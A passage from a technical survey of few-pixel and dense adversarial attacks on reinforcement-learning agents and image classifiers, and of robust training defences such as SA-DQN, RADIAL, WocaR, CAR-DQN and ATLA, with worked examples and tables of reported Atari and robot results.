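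Sparse-RS was tested on ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, with a limit of 10,000 queries. When it changed 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the image, one standard classifier got 98.2% of images wrong. A version of JSMA with full access to the network reached 42.6%, and a version of projected gradient descent adapted to limit the number of changed pixels reached 87.0%. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled the same classifier on every image it had first classified correctly, using a mean of 171 queries and a median of 25.

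A tester can easily adapt this search to an agent by replacing the correct label with the action the agent takes on the clean observation. If the scores are action probabilities, the margin is exactly −D, so Qu's team and Croce's were solving the same problem with different searches.

Sparse-RS tries only the extreme pixel values, while the genetic search can pick any grey level. In an Atari game, a ball or a bullet often has its own shade of grey, and the network may react more strongly to a pixel of that shade than to a white one. None of these studies compared the two approaches on a game, so a tester could let Sparse-RS also try the greys of the game's objects.

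### Relaxing the choice: Sparse-PGD

*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) uses gradients to gradually improve the choice of which pixels to change. The attack keeps a possible new value and a selection score for every pixel, and applies only the k changes with the highest scores. Each step moves the values by the sign of the gradient, as ordinary PGD does, and adjusts the scores by their own gradient. If the same k pixels keep the highest scores for three steps without success, the attack draws new scores at random.

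The attack has two versions. One updates only the values of the k selected pixels, which refines the current choice. The other updates the values of all pixels, including those not yet selected, which helps it explore. Neither version is always better, so Zhong and Liu run both, followed by Sparse-RS, and call the combination Sparse-AutoAttack. An image counts as robust only if all three attacks fail.

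In Zhong and Liu's comparison, Sparse-PGD was well ahead of Sparse-RS on most classifiers when each had fewer than about 1,000 steps. It also did better on large images and with larger pixel budgets. With 10,000 steps, Sparse-RS overtook it on some classifiers, and they note that random search works best when there are few pixels to choose. A budget of one to ten pixels on an 84 × 84 frame seems to fit that description, so Sparse-RS is a sensible first choice for testing an Atari agent.

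Sparse-PGD has an advantage over Sparse-RS when the attacker can't query the target and has to prepare changes on a substitute network. With 20 pixels altered in small photographs, Sparse-PGD's changes fooled a second classifier of a different design 40% to 57% of the time, compared with 28% to 37% for Sparse-RS.

### Letting the gradient suggest and the loss decide

Testing a network with only a gradient attack can overstate its robustness. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives an example from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs in ten categories. A classifier trained against sparse changes still got 80.5% of test images right after the better version of Sparse-PGD had changed 20 pixels in each, but only 61.4% under Sparse-RS. Testing with Sparse-PGD alone would have overstated the classifier's robustness by at least 19 percentage points.

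This happens because the gradient can be a poor predictor of the effect of fully flipping a pixel. For a grey image, the error can be as large as λ/2, where λ limits how fast the gradient changes with that pixel's brightness. The correlation between the predicted and true effects of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28 in nine publicly available CIFAR-10 classifiers, and −0.21 to 0.04 in five ImageNet classifiers. Sparse-PGD follows the gradient even if the result is worse, while Sparse-RS checks every move but doesn't use the gradient even when it would help.

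The 2026 attack, called Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), combines the two. At each step, it proposes swapping some of its k pixels for others. It is more likely to add pixels with a high predicted benefit and to remove pixels that seem to contribute little. It sets each new pixel to one end of its range based on the sign of the gradient, which is more reliable than the gradient's size. GRS then runs the network on the altered image and keeps the swap only if the loss improves. Until a swap succeeds, it doesn't propose the same pixel twice, so it can't use up all its attempts on a few pixels whose predicted benefit is misleading.

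The most important part of GRS's design is checking each swap before accepting it. When GRS accepted every swap, its failure rate on CIFAR-10 images rose by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points. A simplified calculation in the paper shows why. Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels and the attacker may change 20, but only 50 pixels are useful and the attack needs 10 of those. If the gradient carries no information, an attack that accepts every swap succeeds about once in 70 million steps, while one that makes random swaps and keeps only the improvements needs about 300 steps.

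The paper compares GRS with Sparse-AutoAttack in 18 main settings. GRS was stronger or within one percentage point in 17 of them, and significantly stronger in 8. On the classifier for which Sparse-PGD had given misleading results, GRS reduced the share of images classified correctly to 58.0%. GRS needs less than half as many passes through the network as the full Sparse-AutoAttack combination, but it can't replace Sparse-RS when the tester has no access to gradients.

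| Search | What the attacker needs | What the studies tested | Good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | Action probabilities or Q-values | Atari agents | Comparing with the one-pixel results |
| JSMA | Gradients for every action | Atari and StarCraft II agents, image classifiers | Forcing one particular action |
| Sparse-RS | Output scores | Image classifiers | Small budgets, no gradients |
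| Sparse-PGD | Gradients | Image classifiers | Quick tests, larger budgets, substitute networks |
| GRS | Gradients and output scores | Image classifiers | The main test when the weights are available |

### From photographs to a running game

Testing a classifier takes one of these searches per photograph, but testing an agent on a game of 535 decisions takes up to 535. The searches have to run in order because each action affects what the agent sees next. At 10,000 queries per search, one game takes up to 5.35 million queries, compared with 214,000 at the limit of 400.

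This is still practical. On one graphics processor, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, in batches of 500. At that rate, a game of 535 decisions would take about 80 seconds of processor time if the tester runs hundreds of games in parallel. An Atari agent's network is usually much smaller than those classifiers, so the actual time could be lower.

The tester must also decide what counts as success. An attack on a classifier can stop at the first wrong label, but an attack on an agent can continue after the action changes and try to make the agent take the action with the lowest Q-value. To do this, the attacker redefines D as the probability of that worst action minus the highest probability of any other action, and maximises it. This may fail on frames where the attacker could have caused a less harmful wrong action, in which case the attacker can return to the original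 D.

### When to strike

The timing rules from 2017 used dense changes, and so does a later comparison on three games. Yu and Sun (2022), in *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked every frame, a random half of the frames, or only those in which the agent preferred its best action to its worst by more than 0.8. These are the average returns over ten trials, with the same ε in each row:

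| Game | No attack | Every frame | Random half | Strong preference only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 345.8 | 55.3 | 76.1 | 57.7 |
| Pong | 20.6 | −20.7 | −11.4 | −13.4 |
| Chopper Command | 3,260 | 440 | 1,180 | 430 |

In Breakout and Chopper Command, attacking only when the agent strongly preferred one action worked about as well as attacking every frame. In Pong, it worked only slightly better than attacking a random half of the frames, and with ten trials the difference could be due to chance. Yu and Sun don't report how many frames the timed attack altered, so we can't tell how much effort the timing saved.

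Both this rule and the entropy rule treat confidence as a sign that the moment matters, but an agent's confidence may not match what is at stake. Yu and Sun describe a 2020 method that deals with this by predicting the states an attack would lead to and estimating the damage there. The method needs a model of how the game unfolds, and an attacker without one can rely only on the agent's outputs.

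### Concentrated is not the same as few

Some attacks on agents look sparse but don't limit the number of inputs they change. One is advRL-GAN, also built by Yu and Sun, which is itself a reinforcement-learning agent that earns reward when its target loses reward. It alters a compressed description of the observation, and a second network turns the result back into an image. A third network tries to tell these images from real ones, which pushes the attack towards images that look natural. The attacker needs the target's outputs but not its weights.

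After 800,000 training steps, the attack cut the return in Breakout from 345.8 to 38.2, in Pong from 20.6 to −12.1, and in Chopper Command from 3,260 to about 1,767. Pictures of the changes show them clustered around the ball and the paddle, or around the truck that the player protects in Chopper Command. But the training penalises the total size of the change, not the number of pixels changed. In Breakout, the average change per pixel was 0.000095 on a 0-to-1 scale, which adds up to about 0.67 over an 84 × 84 frame. That total could be one pixel changed by two thirds of its range or thousands changed imperceptibly, so the result can't be compared with that of a one-pixel attack.

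The attack on walking robots concentrates its changes in a similar way. Each robot's observation has 34 numbers, and a trained network M marks each as important (1) or not (0). The change to each number is then

ε × [βM + (1 − β)(1 − M)] × the sign of the gradient,

with β between 0 and 1. An important number changes by βε and any other by (1 − β)ε, so every number with a nonzero gradient changes and none changes by more than ε. This is a dense budget with uneven weights.

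Even so, the weighting made the attack more effective. The weighted attack cut the Aliengo's reward from 0.941 to 0.622, while the best ordinary dense attack cut it to 0.674. On the second robot, the ANYmal, it cut the reward by 37%, from 1.141 to 0.714, while the best ordinary attack cut it to 0.782. Zhang, Duan and colleagues report the 37% drop as 45%, apparently because they divided by the Aliengo's clean reward. The attack focused on the body's orientation and the front legs, in a rhythm that may follow the robot's steps.

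*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025), by the same team, sets β automatically from the gradients. The formula keeps β between 0.5 and about 0.73, so even the numbers that M marks as unimportant change by at least 27% of ε. An agent might resist both attacks and still fail if a single sensor reported a wildly wrong value.

### Robots that see

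Few-pixel results for newer image-based agents are harder to find. SEBA and CIVA, two recent attacks on agents that control robots from images or plan with a learned model of the world, both use dense perturbations. The patch attacks on vision-language-action models also change far more than a few pixels. These results don't show whether changing five scattered pixels would be enough to mislead such agents.

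Measuring it would require a different objective, because many robot controllers output continuous quantities, such as how far to turn each joint. Almost any altered pixel changes such an output slightly, so a changed action is no longer a useful sign that the agent was misled, and D has no direct equivalent. A tester could search for the pixels that change the output most, or for those that lead to the action with the lowest estimated return. The tester could use Sparse-RS for either search, since it needs only a number to minimize.

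## Training the agent to withstand altered observations

An agent can be trained on observations altered in ways that a tester has found to mislead it. This is a standard defence for image classifiers, but it has done little to protect agents that play Atari games. The defences that work better change the training loss to penalise the network whenever a small change to the observation could change its action. Almost all of them assume a dense budget, which lets the attacker change every pixel by up to a small amount, usually ε = 1/255.

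### Altered frames in the replay buffer

A DQN learns from a replay buffer, a store of past steps that records each observation, the action taken, the reward and the next observation. In the simplest training defence, the developer attacks the agent while it plays and stores the altered frames in this buffer. With FGSM, each altered frame requires one extra backward pass. Kos and Song tried this defence on Pong in 2017, and Behzadan and Munir tried it on several Atari games later that year. In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, Behzadan and Munir raised the agent's score under attack from −21 to −5.

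Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 with a stronger test. They attacked half of the frames during training, then tested the agents against ten steps of PGD with ε = 1/255. Under that attack, the trained agents scored the same as undefended agents in Pong (−21) and Freeway (0), and lower in BankHeist (9.4 compared with 56.4). The training also reduced return on unaltered frames, from 21.0 to 10.1 in Pong and from 34.0 to 25.4 in Freeway.

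In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) attribute this mainly to the network itself. They argue that the main weakness in Atari games is probably that the network extracts the wrong features from slightly altered images. Limiting how much the Q-values can change addresses this weakness directly, while extra training frames address it only indirectly.

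The Q-learning loss may also contribute. For each stored step, it corrects only the Q-value of the action the agent took, whereas an attack works by changing which action has the highest Q-value. The replay buffer also keeps altered frames long after the network's weights have changed, when other alterations may do more harm.

### SA-DQN: a penalty when another action can overtake

Zhang and colleagues' own defence, SA-DQN, leaves the buffer alone and adds a penalty to the loss:

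loss = Q-learning loss + κ · Σ max{ D(s), −c }

D(s) = max over ŝ in B(s), and over a ≠ a*, of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ]

Here a* is the action the network ranks first on the true observation s, and B(s) contains every observation within ε of s. The sum runs over a batch of stored observations, κ sets the strength of the penalty, and c is a small positive constant. If some change within ε makes another action rank above a*, D(s) is positive and training reduces it. Once a* scores at least c higher than every other action throughout B(s), the penalty stays at −c and no longer affects the network's weights.

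The penalty follows from the bound on lost return described earlier, which depends on how far an attacker can shift the action probabilities. For a DQN that shift is either 0 or 1, so the penalty is designed to keep the top action unchanged. It preserves whichever action the network currently ranks highest, even a bad one.

The hard part is finding the maximum over B(s). PGD searches for a single harmful observation and may miss the worst one. Convex relaxation instead replaces each nonlinear unit of the network with simpler upper and lower limits. This gives every Q-value a range that is certain to contain it for all observations in B(s), though the range may be wider than necessary. Computing these ranges requires a constant factor more computation than an ordinary pass through the network.

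Take an agent with three actions and c = 0.1:

| Action | Q-value on the true observation | Lower bound in B(s) | Upper bound in B(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Stay | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Down | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The agent prefers "up". Within the bounds, the value of "up" could fall to 1.6 and the value of "stay" could rise to 2.0, so the penalty is 2.0 − 1.6 = 0.4. "Down" would still be 0.7 below "up". But "stay" may never reach 2.0 on the same observation that lowers "up" to 1.6. Suppose PGD finds an observation where "up" is worth 1.8 and "stay" 1.9, which gives a penalty of 0.1. The true value of D(s) then lies somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4. If training later raises the lower bound for "up" to 1.9 and reduces the upper bound for "stay" to 1.75, the difference is −0.15, but the penalty is −0.1, its lower limit.

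These are Zhang and colleagues' average returns over 50 episodes. The first number in each cell is the clean return, and the second is the return under ten-step PGD with ε = 1/255:

| Training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered frames in the buffer | 10.1 / −21.0 | 25.4 / 0.0 | 1,126 / 9.4 | 22,944 / 14 |
| SA-DQN with PGD | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 1,245 / 1,006 | 34,032 / 20,402 |
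| SA-DQN with convex relaxation | 21.0 / 21.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1,235 / 1,232 | 44,638 / 44,732 |

SA-DQN produced more robust agents with convex relaxation than with PGD, and a 50-step PGD attack lowered their return no more than a 10-step one. In Freeway, however, their clean return was 30.0, compared with 34.0 for an undefended DQN. SA-DQN with PGD kept almost all of the clean return in that game but lost 30% of it under attack.

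### RADIAL: overlap weighted by what a mistake would cost

SA-DQN reacts just as strongly when two actions are equally good as when one of them would be a disaster. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, correct this with a method called RADIAL. Its loss is κ times the ordinary loss plus (1 − κ) times an adversarial loss, which for a DQN is

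Σ over actions y of gap(y) × overlap(y)

gap(y) = max{ 0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y) }

overlap(y) = max{ 0, upper bound of Q(y) − lower bound of Q(a) + ½ gap(y) }

where a is the action the agent took. The extra half-gap makes training aim for a safety margin as well as for ranges that don't overlap.

With the numbers above and "up" as the action taken, "stay" has a gap of 0.3 and an overlap of 0.55, so it contributes 0.165. "Down" has a gap of 1.5 and an overlap of 0.05, so it contributes 0.075, even though its value can't exceed that of "up" within the bounds. The total is 0.24. If all three of the numbers for "stay" are raised by 0.29, it is worth 1.99 on the true observation. The SA-DQN penalty then rises to 0.69, but the contribution of "stay" to RADIAL's loss falls to about 0.007, because choosing "stay" by mistake would now lose only 0.01 in value.

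RADIAL gets its ranges from interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation. It uses the sum of absolute weights, as for the linear score earlier, to calculate how far each unit in the first layer can move. It then feeds these ranges into the next layer and continues to the output. Oikarinen and colleagues needed 17 hours to train a RADIAL agent, including the ordinary training it starts from, compared with 35 hours for SA-DQN on the same hardware.

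They trained both kinds of agent with ε = 1/255, then attacked every frame using ten-step PGD with larger values of ε as well:

| Agent | ε in the test | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended DQN | No attack | 21.0 | 33.9 | 1,325.5 | 43,390 |
| Undefended DQN | 1/255 | −21.0 | 0.0 | 29.5 | 0 |
| SA-DQN | No attack | 21.0 | 30.0 | 1,237.6 | 45,870 |
| SA-DQN | 1/255 | 21.0 | 30.0 | 1,237.0 | 44,300 |
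| SA-DQN | 3/255 | 21.0 | 30.05 | 1,213.0 | 20,170 |
| SA-DQN | 5/255 | −19.75 | 27.65 | 1,130.0 | 3,350 |
| RADIAL-DQN | No attack | 21.0 | 33.2 | 1,349.5 | 44,495 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 1/255 | 21.0 | 33.35 | 1,349.5 | 44,445 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 3/255 | 21.0 | 33.4 | 1,348.0 | 39,560 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 5/255 | 21.0 | 29.1 | 1,182.5 | 23,820 |

RADIAL barely reduced the agent's return on unaltered observations, and it kept much of its protection against perturbations five times as large as those used in training. In Freeway, the agent's return rose slightly under the weaker attacks. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that this version of PGD is designed only to change the agent's action, and a different action is sometimes better. They take this as a sign that the attack is weak.

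They also found that some undefended agents coped surprisingly well. In Pong, agents trained with A3C, an older relative of PPO, scored 21.0 at both 1/255 and 3/255 but dropped to −17.85 at 5/255. In RoadRunner, the A3C agent kept 31,040 of its 34,420 points at 1/255 but only 3,025 at 3/255. The likely causes are more randomness in A3C's training and a different network, with max-pooling layers that pass on only the largest value in each small area. A fair test of a defence therefore compares the defended agent with an undefended one that has the same network and learning algorithm. Max-pooling also has no obvious benefit against few-pixel attacks, since it may pass on a single extreme value.

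Atari agents play the same levels over and over, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tried ProcGen, a set of image-based games with computer-generated levels. They trained PPO agents on 200 levels and tested them on new ones. On new levels of Fruitbot, ten-step PGD with ε = 5/255 cut ordinary PPO's return from 26.1 to 8.5, but RADIAL-PPO's only from 26.1 to 25.8. On the training levels, RADIAL training lowered PPO's return without an attack from 30.2 to 28.0 in Fruitbot and from 8.7 to 6.6 in Jumper.

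### WocaR: staying away from dangerous situations

SA-DQN and RADIAL treat each observation separately. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, point out that two routes can be equally good without an attack but differ greatly in how well the agent does under one. If one route passes close to a bomb, a single wrong step can end the episode, so a robust agent should take the other. Their method, worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR), therefore estimates how much reward an attacker could make the agent lose over the rest of the episode.

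It trains a second value network, the worst-attack critic, with this target:

r + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of Q_worst(s′, a′)

A(s′) is the set of actions that an attacker could make the agent choose with a change within the budget. Suppose the reward is 0, γ is 0.99, and the next state offers three actions worth 5, 3 and −10. An ordinary target uses the value of the best action, which gives 4.95. If the attacker can cause the action worth 3 but not the one worth −10, the worst-attack target is 2.97. If the attacker can cause all three, it is −9.9. Convex relaxation is used to find A(s′), and may include actions that no attack can cause. These extra actions can make the estimate too pessimistic, but never too optimistic.

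A second loss term trains the policy to prefer actions with a high worst-attack value. A third keeps the policy's output steady when observations change within the budget, and it weights each state by the difference between its highest and lowest Q-values. Lin and colleagues' 2017 attack used a similar gap in the agent's preferences to decide which frames to alter, so WocaR concentrates its protection on much the same moments.

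The worst-attack critic learns from steps already in the buffer, so the method needs no extra play. Training took about 18 hours for 6 million frames, one hour more than RADIAL. Liang and colleagues tested the agents with ε = 3/255 and three attacks. PGD took ten steps, MinBest lowered the probability of the agent's preferred action, and PA-AD used an attacker that was itself trained by reinforcement learning:

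| Agent | Pong: clean | PGD | MinBest | PA-AD | BankHeist: clean | PGD | MinBest | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −9.7 | −19.0 | 1,308 | 0 | 119 | 102 |
| SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 18.7 | 1,245 | 1,176 | 1,024 | 489 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 19.5 | 13.2 | 1,178 | 1,176 | 928 | 508 |
| WocaR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.8 | 19.7 | 1,220 | 1,214 | 1,045 | 754 |

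All three defences look nearly perfect under PGD. SA-DQN and RADIAL lose more than half of their return in BankHeist under PA-AD, and WocaR loses 38%. Yet PGD is the strongest of the three attacks against the undefended DQN, so testing against a single attack is not enough. The undefended agent fared no better in the other two games at 3/255. In Freeway, PGD cut its return from 34.0 to 0 and PA-AD cut it to 4.7. In RoadRunner, PGD cut it from 45,527 to 0 and PA-AD cut it to 203.

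The BankHeist figures for RADIAL need some caution. Liang and colleagues report a clean return of 1,178 and 1,176 under PGD at 3/255, while Oikarinen and colleagues measured 1,349.5 and 1,348. The difference could come from retraining the agent or from a different test set-up. Liang's table also lists the same average and spread, 1,176 ± 63, for SA-DQN and RADIAL under PGD, which may be a copying error.

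### CAR-DQN, and whether a perfect defence can exist

All of these methods use a weight to balance ordinary return against robustness, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* that, in principle, an agent need not give up some of one to get the other. They assume the attacker can only replace an observation with one that calls for the same best action. Under this assumption, the policy that is best without an attack is also best under attack, in every state.

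Zhang and colleagues proved that an optimal policy under attack does not always exist. In their three-state example, the attacker can make any state look like any other, including states that call for different actions. Always taking the first action earns a discounted return of 100 from two of the states and 0 from the third, while choosing at random earns 50 from each, and no policy does best from all three. Li's assumption rules out such an attacker. Both results are therefore correct, and which one applies depends on the attacker's budget.

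Li and colleagues argue that exceptions to their assumption are rare in complex tasks. They occur near states where two actions tie for best, or where the true Q-values jump. Some ties are unavoidable. If the values change smoothly and "up" is best in one state and "down" in another, the two must tie somewhere in between. These ties matter little for a small dense change, because the attacker can cross the boundary only from states close to it, where both actions are worth almost the same.

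An attacker who changes only a few pixels can greatly change what an observation shows. The ball in Pong covers only a few pixels of the 84 × 84 frame, so about ten changes per frame may be enough to erase it and redraw it elsewhere. The altered observation could then match a real one that calls for a different action. If it matches exactly, no training can teach the network to tell the two apart from that observation alone. Huang and colleagues' earlier attack did part of this by adding a fake ball to a frame of Pong.

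Even if the ordinary optimal policy is robust to small dense changes, a DQN trained to find it is fragile. Li and colleagues attribute this to how the loss measures error. The Bellman error is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, and ordinary training minimises its average over the states the agent visits, which still allows large errors in some states. For example, if the states are points on a line from 0 to 1 and the agent chooses a wrong action in an interval 0.00001 wide every 0.001, it is wrong in only 1% of states, but an attacker who can shift the observation by 0.001 can always reach one of those intervals. They prove that, in one example environment, an agent can have a very small average error and still be open to attack in almost every state. If the largest error is small, only states near where the best action really changes are at risk.

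CAR-DQN therefore tries to minimise the Bellman infinity-error, the largest Bellman error over all states and actions. No one can compute that maximum for a game with images, so the method minimises an approximation. In training runs on the four Atari games with five random seeds, the agent's return under ten-step PGD closely followed its clean return. That fits the theory, but SA-DQN and RADIAL also looked nearly perfect under PGD before PA-AD showed that they were vulnerable.

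### Training against a learned attacker

PGD picks the change that looks worst at the current step. A stronger attacker plans ahead and may lead the agent into situations that lower its reward only later. Finding the best attack on a fixed agent is a reinforcement learning problem in which the attacker's action is the change to the observation and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Zhang and colleagues built such an attacker in 2021 and tested it on simulated robots. Earlier attacks made the four-legged Ant stop moving, but the learned attack made it walk backwards, which cut its average return from 5,687 to −872.

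Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) is a defence that trains the agent and an attacker in turn. The agent plays against the current attacker and updates its policy, then the attacker plays against the updated agent and updates its own policy, and the cycle repeats. Some agents also had an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier observations and actions. An agent whose observations may be false can work out more about the true state from its history than from a single observation.

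Each cell of this table gives the clean return, then the lowest return under six kinds of dense attack. SA-PPO is the PPO version of SA-DQN, and penalises changes in the action probabilities:

| Robot (ε) | Undefended PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA with LSTM | ATLA with LSTM and SA penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
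| Ant (0.15) | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Combining a learned attacker, a memory and the smoothness penalty produced the most robust agents on all four robots. Without the penalty, ATLA did poorly on the Ant, which has the largest observation at 111 numbers.

In an Atari game, the attacker has to learn a change to all 28,224 inputs, and Liang and colleagues note that its problem can be harder than the agent's. The attacker also needs its own practice games, which roughly doubles the play and computation. ATLA's experiments covered only the four robots. Training against one kind of attacker can also produce odd habits. Liang and colleagues found that a Walker2d agent trained with PA-ATLA, a later version of ATLA, hopped on one leg, while their own agent learned to lower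 its body. The hopping may mean that the PA-ATLA agent had adapted too closely to its training opponent.

A learned attacker might need less computation if it could change only a few pixels. To alter one pixel, it has to output only a row, a column and a brightness, instead of 28,224 changes. This would be worth testing for anyone who wants ATLA's benefits on images.

### Does the robustness come from training or from the choice of action?

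Another family of defences keeps track of which true states are possible. In belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning, the agent knows the attacker's budget and maintains a set M of states that fit everything it has observed and done. For each action, it finds the lowest Q-value over the states in M that could have produced the current observation, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest. The original method uses this worst-case rule both to set the training targets and to choose actions after training.

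Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, separated the two uses. Their variant, PB-GT, practises under attack with the worst-case rule but learns from ordinary Q-learning targets. They then tested each set of learned Q-values with both ways of choosing an action. The main test was a 5 × 5 grid with a pot of gold, a bomb and a cost of 1 per step, where the attacker could misreport the agent's position by one cell. These are mean returns over 500 training runs, first without an attack and then in the worst of 22 conditions (21 learned attackers and no attack):

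| Training | Ordinary choice of action | Worst-case choice of action |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | 7 / −969 | Not tested |
| PB-GT | 7 / −950 | −732 / −848 |
| Worst-case targets | −15 / −976 | −687 / −744 |

Most of PB-GT's protection came from using the worst-case rule to choose actions after training. With an ordinary choice of action, it was barely more robust than standard Q-learning, even though it had trained under attack. So a developer who drops the worst-case rule after training to save computation loses most of the protection. PB-GT's updates use the true states, so attacks during training affect only which actions the agent tries. SA-DQN and RADIAL apply penalties to the Q-values themselves, so this result is weaker evidence about those methods.

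The worst-case rule also performed very badly when nobody attacked. The agent usually had to consider three or four possible positions, some of them next to the bomb, and about 70% of its episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit. A one-cell error is very large on a grid this small. On a continuous version of the same grid with a smaller allowed error, the worst-case rule did almost as well as standard Q-learning without an attack, with a return of 3.7 against 4.1. Under a matched attack, the worst-case agent scored 2.0 and the standard one −20.8. Venkatesh and colleagues also cite the original method's Atari scores without an attack, 19.9 in Pong and 28.8 in Freeway, where an undefended agent gets about 21 and 34.

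For few-pixel attacks on images, the main obstacle would be searching through the possible original frames. If an attacker may have changed one pixel of an 84 × 84 frame, there are about 1.8 million possibilities, and the agent would have to consider them all at every decision or find a reliable shortcut.

### Adjusting the attack to the situation

Anyone who trains an agent under attack also has to decide how strong to make the attack. If it is too strong, the agent never completes the task and has nothing to learn from, but if it is too weak, the agent learns little about resisting attacks. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the right strength depends on the situation. For example, an agent can recover from a badly wrong observation when crossing an open field but not when crossing a narrow bridge.

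They limit the attack in each state so that a well-adapted agent could still earn at least

worst-case return + α × (clean return − worst-case return).

If the clean return from a state is 100, the worst-case return is 20 and α is 0.6, the attack must still allow a return of at least 68. A learned value function estimates the return for 40 possible attack strengths, and the method finds the strongest attack that meets this target. It then draws the strength at random, mostly from below that limit, with an occasional much stronger attack. The method requires two additional value networks, which must be updated continually as the agent changes.

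The experiments used HalfCheetah, whose observation has 17 numbers. The main limit on attacks was an L2 change of 0.3. Schott and colleagues took a trained agent and trained it for another 30 million steps, with three random seeds per setting. Agents trained against one fixed attack strength resisted that strength but did worse against weaker and stronger attacks. Training with random strengths protected agents against a wider range of attacks. The adaptive method with α = 0.6 did better under attack than both and earned a higher return without an attack.

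The strength of a few-pixel attack would naturally be measured by the number of pixels it changes. In Breakout, training could then allow ten altered pixels while the ball is far from the paddle, and only one or two just before it arrives. The method adjusts only the strength and takes the direction of the attack from an existing algorithm, so a developer would still need a few-pixel search fast enough to run at every training step.

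## Whether robustness to dense changes carries over to few pixels

A literature search found no study that measures how many pixels an attacker must change to mislead an agent trained with SA-DQN, RADIAL, WocaR or CAR-DQN, though one may exist. The evidence comes mostly from image classifiers. Training them against dense changes gives some protection against 10-pixel changes to a small photograph, but very little against 20-pixel changes.

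### The missing experiment

Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, came closest to a direct test. They ran JSMA, FGSM and PGD against agents in a spacecraft-landing simulator (LunarLander) and a motorway-driving simulator. The agents read 8 numbers in the first and 25 in the second, not images. JSMA altered the two most influential numbers at each step. On LunarLander, a DQN kept 92% of its clean return under JSMA, 85% under PGD and 79% under FGSM, averaged over attack strengths from 0 to 0.05. Mohan and colleagues call JSMA the weakest of the three attacks on LunarLander, which is true for the DQN, but an agent trained with SAC, a method for continuous actions, kept 80% under JSMA and 97% under FGSM.

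These results are weak evidence about few-pixel attacks. Changing two numbers alters a quarter of an 8-number observation, while changing ten pixels alters about 0.14% of an Atari frame. The attack strength also capped how far each number could move, whereas a few-pixel attacker can turn a black pixel white. All the defences were filters placed in front of an ordinary network, and the team lists adversarial training as future work.

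Another library, advrl, does include robust training methods. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) lists its attacks, and none limits the number of altered inputs. Behzadan and Munir ran JSMA on an Atari DQN in 2017, but that agent had no defence.

The experiment would take little compute. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) attacks existing SA-DQN and RADIAL agents with dense changes, and notes that they take a single frame instead of a stack of four. For these agents, one pixel is one of 7,056 input values, and an altered frame affects only one decision. Testing each pixel at black and at white takes 14,112 passes through the network per decision, or about 7.5 million for a game of 535 decisions, which a graphics processor can manage for a network this small.

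### The case for expecting some protection

Training against dense changes makes an agent's outputs less sensitive to changes in the observation and widens the gap between the best action and the runner-up, both of which should help against any attack. Suppose the outputs can shift by at most a constant times the L2 size of the change. In a single 84 × 84 frame, changing every pixel by 1/255 has an L2 size of 0.33, and turning one pixel from black to white has a size of 1. By this measure, one flipped pixel is equivalent to a dense change of about 3/255, four pixels to about 6/255, and ten to almost 10/255.

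RADIAL agents kept nearly all of their return in three of four Atari games when each pixel could change by up to 3/255. If only the L2 size of a change mattered, they should withstand about one flipped pixel in those games. But the dense tests used only small changes to each pixel, so they could miss one very influential pixel, as in the linear example earlier.

Networks with a built-in limit on their sensitivity would close that gap. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) trained four such designs to play Pong, but tested them with noise and PGD, not with large changes to a few pixels.

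Even against dense attacks, the protection fades as the changes grow. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) gives these returns for one Atari game under 30-step PGD:

| Agent | ε = 5/255 | ε = 10/255 | ε = 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended DQN | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SA-DQN | 985 | 0 | 0 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 7,195 | 495 | 0 |

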